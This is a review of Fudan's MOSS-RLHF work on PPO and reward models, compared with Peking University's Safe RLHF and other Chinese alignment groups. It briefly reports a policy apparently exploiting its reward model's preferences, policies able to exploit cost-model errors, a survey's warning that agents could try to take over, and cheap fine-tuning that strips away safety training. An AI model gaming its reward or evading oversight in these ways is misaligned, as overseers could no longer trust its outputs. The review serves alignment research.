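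An appendix on translation seems to contain a small case of the same problem. The team trained a translation model with PPO to produce faithful, expressive and elegant text. After 500 steps, it correctly restored the words "prominent, well-to-do", which the SFT model had dropped from a sentence about a family. By 1,000 steps, it was imitating classical Chinese and had garbled the location of the family's city. Its English version of a Li Bai poem had acquired phrases such as "bend mine eyes to think of home". The report presents the poem as a gain in elegance, but a policy would produce similar text if it had learned a mannerism that its reward model scores highly.

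In harmlessness comparisons judged by GPT-4, MetaRM beat ordinary PPO by 54% to 15%. It also won by 49% to 35% against direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Both comparisons use MetaRM's best round, which Dou and colleagues chose after seeing the results, so the margins are somewhat inflated. MetaRM kept its lead on prompts from two other datasets, including Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

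### When all ten models are wrong

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was incomplete and not very rigorous, and that they used only one model size and collected no new preference data. They also relied heavily on GPT-4, which labelled all or part of two of the three validation sets and then judged the answers of the policies trained with the cleaned reward models. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 91% of the time, close to the 93% agreement among the humans. This supports using GPT-4 to judge final answers, but gives less support for using it at nearly every stage of the same experiment.

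A more basic problem is that the ten reward models are hardly independent. They share a dataset and a training method, and the only difference the report describes is the order of the data. Averaging their scores largely cancels random errors but not shared ones. The first report had found that a reward model gave higher scores to long answers with invented facts. If all ten have this preference, a correct human label on such a pair gets a negative preference strength, and flipping it puts the mistake into the training data. Even among the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 82, or 16.4%. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the whole group would correct 418 labels and create 82 new errors. That is a net benefit, but it shrinks quickly as preference strength approaches zero.

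An outside study supports part of the approach. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on HH-RLHF and ranked pairs by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores. GPT-4 then judged each of 512 pairs twelve times. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest, where it also gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs. Across three base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, reward models trained only on pairs with large gaps were better calibrated and led to better policies.

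This is good evidence for discarding ambiguous pairs, which one reward model was enough to find, but it is no evidence for flipping labels. Lin and colleagues' filter ignores the direction of the gap, so it would keep a pair like the dialogue about studying with its original label.

Later work by the Fudan group found an error that voting is unlikely to catch, because ten reward models that shared it would still agree with each other. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and then deleted more and more of the conversation before the answer, starting from the beginning. With 90% of it gone, accuracy had fallen only from 72.0% to 68.5%. The reward model scored answers largely without regard to what the user had asked.

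The figure exaggerates the problem a little, because the relevant part of a conversation tends to come at the end and the last 10% often contains some of the question. Still, the reward model was right on 61.8% of pairs with 97% of the conversation deleted, well above chance. The researchers also edited some conversations so that a good answer no longer fitted, but the answer kept its high score.

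Their remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the answer. The training loss then encourages the reward model to give these parts more attention, spread fairly evenly over their tokens. AttnRM changes only the training objective, not the preference pairs. Policies trained with it beat those trained with a standard reward model by 36% to 20% on harmlessness and by 62% to 29% on summaries. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis and divides the reward into a part that depends on the answer alone and a part that also depends on the prompt.

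In July 2026 the group published a more general remedy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, trace the neglect of the prompt to pairs in which one answer is better almost regardless of the question. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly without using the prompt, so it learns to ignore the prompt. DARM adds a term to the loss based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the prompt adds about the score once the answer is known. This is zero if the score depends on the answer alone, and training pushes it up. The resulting reward models were more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and they produced better policies. The pairs that DARM treats as risky may well include some with very high preference strength, since ten reward models will easily agree on an answer that is better whatever the question.

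## Who used the work, who continued it, and the comparison with Peking University

On 25 March 2025, the MOSS-RLHF repository had 1,338 stars (bookmarks) and 97 forks (copies that a user can change) on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. That is a good number of stars for a university's training code, but neither count shows that anybody trained a model with the code.

The team created the repository on 5 July 2023 and last changed it on 3 March 2024. A year later, 39 questions and bug reports were still open. The instructions specify a 2022 version of the programming library PyTorch and Meta's original LLaMA-7B. Anyone starting an RLHF project now would more likely choose a framework such as OpenRLHF or ByteDance's verl, which support newer models and offer GRPO as well as PPO.

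Other researchers took up the same questions, often with their own tools. Lin and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by reward gap using a reward model they had trained, although Fudan had already published ten models' scores for every pair. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance pre-trained their own critics. These studies suggest that the Fudan group had picked real problems, but they are not examples of researchers using its files. Interest in plain PPO has also declined, and a Chinese-language review, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, presents newer algorithms designed for language models as the way forward.

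According to the repository page, the first report won the best paper award at a workshop on instruction tuning at NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The workshop programme lists it under another title, *Delve into PPO*, by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, with 19 authors instead of 27. Of the five people who had worked on both MOSS and the original report, only Xuanjing Huang is listed on the workshop version, further evidence that the RLHF work belonged to Zhang and Gui's side of the laboratory. A workshop award counts for less than one from the main conference, but the organisers of such a workshop know this kind of training well.

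### The students and the companies

Rui Zheng, first author of the 2023 report, studied electronic engineering before starting a doctorate at Fudan under Qi Zhang in 2020. On a personal website, Zheng mentioned expecting to graduate in June 2024 and looking for a postdoctoral position, and listed research interests in aligning models with human preferences and using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

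Shihan Dou, the second author, kept working on reward models and led both the MetaRM paper and the 2025 study of reward models that ignore the conversation. The second report lists its four equal contributors in random order, so Binghai Wang's name comes first by chance.

Zhiheng Xi moved towards research on agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. Xi was the first author of a long survey of agents that the Fudan group published in September 2023. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* drew attention to the survey's section on risks, where the Fudan researchers write that people may be unable to control such agents reliably, and that agents more intelligent than humans could try to take over the world if they developed ambitions. The two RLHF reports deal with much more ordinary failures, such as a model supplying a plan for a scam.

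Employees of two companies also took part. ByteDance staff were co-authors in 2023, and the second report's 27 authors included Lixing Shen and Zhan Chen of Hikvision. The author lists do not show whether the companies contributed money, computing power or only people's time, or whether they used the results in their products.

### What the group said in public

The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin covered the launch in July 2023. Its article, *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了*, credits the work to Gui and Zhang's research group and says the group wanted to share its technical details and code to advance alignment training in China. It quotes only Zheng, who said that PPO was the key to stable training but that the reward model's quality set the upper limit on performance. Zheng added that the team would now try to build better reward models, which became the subject of the second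 report.

According to the article, the group planned to connect PPO-max to MOSS and publish the result as a model called MOSS-RLHF. No such model is on the repository's release list, so the confusing name seems to be left over from that plan.

Jiqizhixin also describes the result as China's first Chinese-language model aligned through RLHF. The team never released the Chinese policy model, so outsiders could not test it. The sample answers in the article are mixed. Asked how to steal a wallet from somebody's back pocket, the SFT model gives instructions. The RLHF model refuses and offers advice on protecting a wallet, but it also falsely states that nobody can steal one from a back pocket unnoticed.

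This coverage does not include Qi Zhang's own views on openness or AI risk. He has explained RLHF at length in a Chinese textbook written with Gui, Zheng and Huang. It has separate parts on pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with code, data sources and advice on common difficulties. According to the publisher, the book draws on their team's experience of developing MOSS from scratch. That makes it a little more likely that Zhang worked on the chatbot's early development, although a publisher has an obvious reason to mention MOSS on the cover of a book about language models.

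### Safe RLHF and its two models

Wang and colleagues found that their cleaned reward models helped less with ordinary requests than with harmful prompts. They suspected that this was because learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to be harmless, but left the question for future work. A team at Peking University had already designed a training method to address this conflict.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is detailed and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal consequences. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so annotators who can give only one label have to decide which matters more, and they will decide differently.

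The Peking team therefore asked for the judgements separately. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked two answers by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness labels and 66.5% of the safety labels, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The improvement is modest. About a third of the judgements still conflicted, so this method also has the problem of noisy labels that Fudan tried to repair.

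The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness labels train a second one, the cost model, whose score C rises with the harm in an answer. Its loss has two extra terms:

−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l))

In this formula, y_w is the more *harmful* of the two answers. The label s is +1 if annotators marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, and the other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. For example, an unsafe answer's own term adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

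This gives zero a meaning that it lacks in an ordinary reward model. Adding ten points to every cost would put all the safe answers on the wrong side of zero, and the loss would rise sharply. Developers need such a fixed point to set a limit on harm.

### The constrained objective

Ideally, every answer the policy writes would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. Let J_R(θ) be the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, and let J_C(θ) be its average cost plus a constant d. Training aims to maximize J_R while keeping J_C at or below zero. A larger d makes the limit stricter.

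The team turns this into a single problem with the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)]

λ is the price of harm. The software alternates between two updates. It first uses PPO to improve the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price: upwards if the average cost is over the limit, downwards if it is under.

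Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.2, the dangerous answer is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and the refusal 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so training favours the dangerous answer. At λ = 1, the values are 1 and 3, and training favours the refusal. The two are equal at λ = 0.5. If the policy gives too many dangerous answers, λ rises past that point. Once the policy is safe enough, λ falls again and gives helpfulness more weight, which is meant to keep the model from refusing everything.

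### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They ran the procedure three times, collecting new answers and labels in each round, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges also preferred Beaver-v3 in direct comparisons, by about 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

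The 2.45% comes from the team's own test set, which included some of the prompts from its attacks on earlier versions, so a new attacker would probably find more failures. The limit also applies to *predicted* cost. The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. A policy can learn to exploit these errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. The work covers only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

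The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, also did worse than the adjustable λ. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do about as well as the value the adjustable λ settles on, and the best weight may lie between those the team tested. The practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that developers do not have to find that weight by trial and error.

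### Two different kinds of release

The two universities worked on RLHF at the same time. Zheng and colleagues posted the first Fudan report on 11 July 2023. That month, the Peking team's *BeaverTails* (2023) presented a preference dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and an early training run with an adjustable penalty for harm. The full Safe RLHF paper followed in October, three months before Fudan's second report.

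The Fudan researchers wanted to know why PPO fails and how to make it work, and later how to clean existing preference data. The Peking University researchers wanted a model that stays within a stated safety limit. The two groups' results are compatible because Safe RLHF also trains with PPO and a KL penalty, so a badly tuned PPO run would ruin it too.

The Peking release was more complete. Dai and colleagues published the training code and the data from all three rounds, including their attack prompts, although they acknowledged that somebody could use these to train a harmful model. They also released Beaver's reward and cost models. Fudan withheld its Chinese preference pairs and instead released Anthropic's data with added scores, so outsiders got no new human judgements from Fudan.

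*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the reward and cost models from Peking University's Beaver for both training and evaluation, and compares its own method with Beaver. Using the same models for both tends to inflate the new method's results, because the policy has been optimised for exactly those scores. In the Fudan group, Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking team's public dataset, on which the first Beaver reward and cost models were trained.

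New methods also build on Safe RLHF, and several try to fix a weakness in its limit on average cost. A policy can meet that limit and still give a few very harmful answers if enough harmless ones offset them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two replacements: HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable λ, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that work with images as well as text.

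Safe RLHF attracted this kind of follow-up probably because it offers a named objective that other people can modify and a published baseline they can try to beat. But engineers may copy a KL coefficient or a clipping limit from Fudan's list of PPO settings without mentioning the source, so Fudan's practical influence is probably greater than it appears from published papers.

### Fudan among other Chinese groups

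Several other Chinese organisations have released important data, models or methods for alignment. In October 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University published UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The American company Hugging Face used it to train its Zephyr chatbot that month. DeepSeek's open models and its GRPO algorithm later had a far greater effect on how developers do reinforcement learning than the PPO work at Fudan or Peking University.

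Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution, is better known for testing. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* highlights its widely used evaluation platform, OpenCompass, and its safety benchmark, SALAD-Bench. Xipeng Qiu of the Fudan group helped lead the laboratory's FLAMES project, which tests models' Chinese-language answers for fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. FLAMES's definition of morality includes traditional Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. The best of 12 models scored only 63%, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*.

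In another joint study, researchers from the laboratory, Fudan and an American university fine-tuned aligned open models on just 100 malicious examples, which took one hour on one graphics card. Concordia AI reported that the models then produced harmful content and largely kept their other abilities. RLHF therefore offers little protection against someone who wants to undo it once a developer has released a model's weights.

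Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety research in China, has also tried to identify the main research groups. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists eleven, including Fudan's NLP group. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers about the safety of advanced models. When Concordia raised its standard, it removed five groups from its previous list, from October 2023, but kept Fudan.

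Concordia does not mention the two RLHF reports in the technical section. It credits the Fudan group with work on making models forget selected information, teaching agents social norms, watermarking generated text, and ToolSword, a framework for studying safety when models use tools. In the section's summary, Concordia says that Chinese alignment research has moved beyond improvements to RLHF. The omission is weak evidence against the reports, because nearly all the papers in the section appeared in the preceding six months and the first report is older than that. Concordia also left out Safe RLHF and, for Peking University, chose newer papers by its senior author, Yaodong Yang.

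The Peking researchers have also presented themselves more clearly as specialists in alignment. Yang co-authored a comprehensive survey of the field in October 2023, and Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) published *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese introduction with a website of tutorials and papers. Three Concordia staff members co-authored the 2023 survey, so the organisation is not an entirely independent judge of the two universities.

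The newsletter AI Safety in China names Peking and Tsinghua universities, but not Fudan, among the founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's official AI safety network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Tsinghua as the network's organisational centre and Shanghai AI Laboratory as another member. Fudan researchers who work with the laboratory so have an indirect connection to the network.
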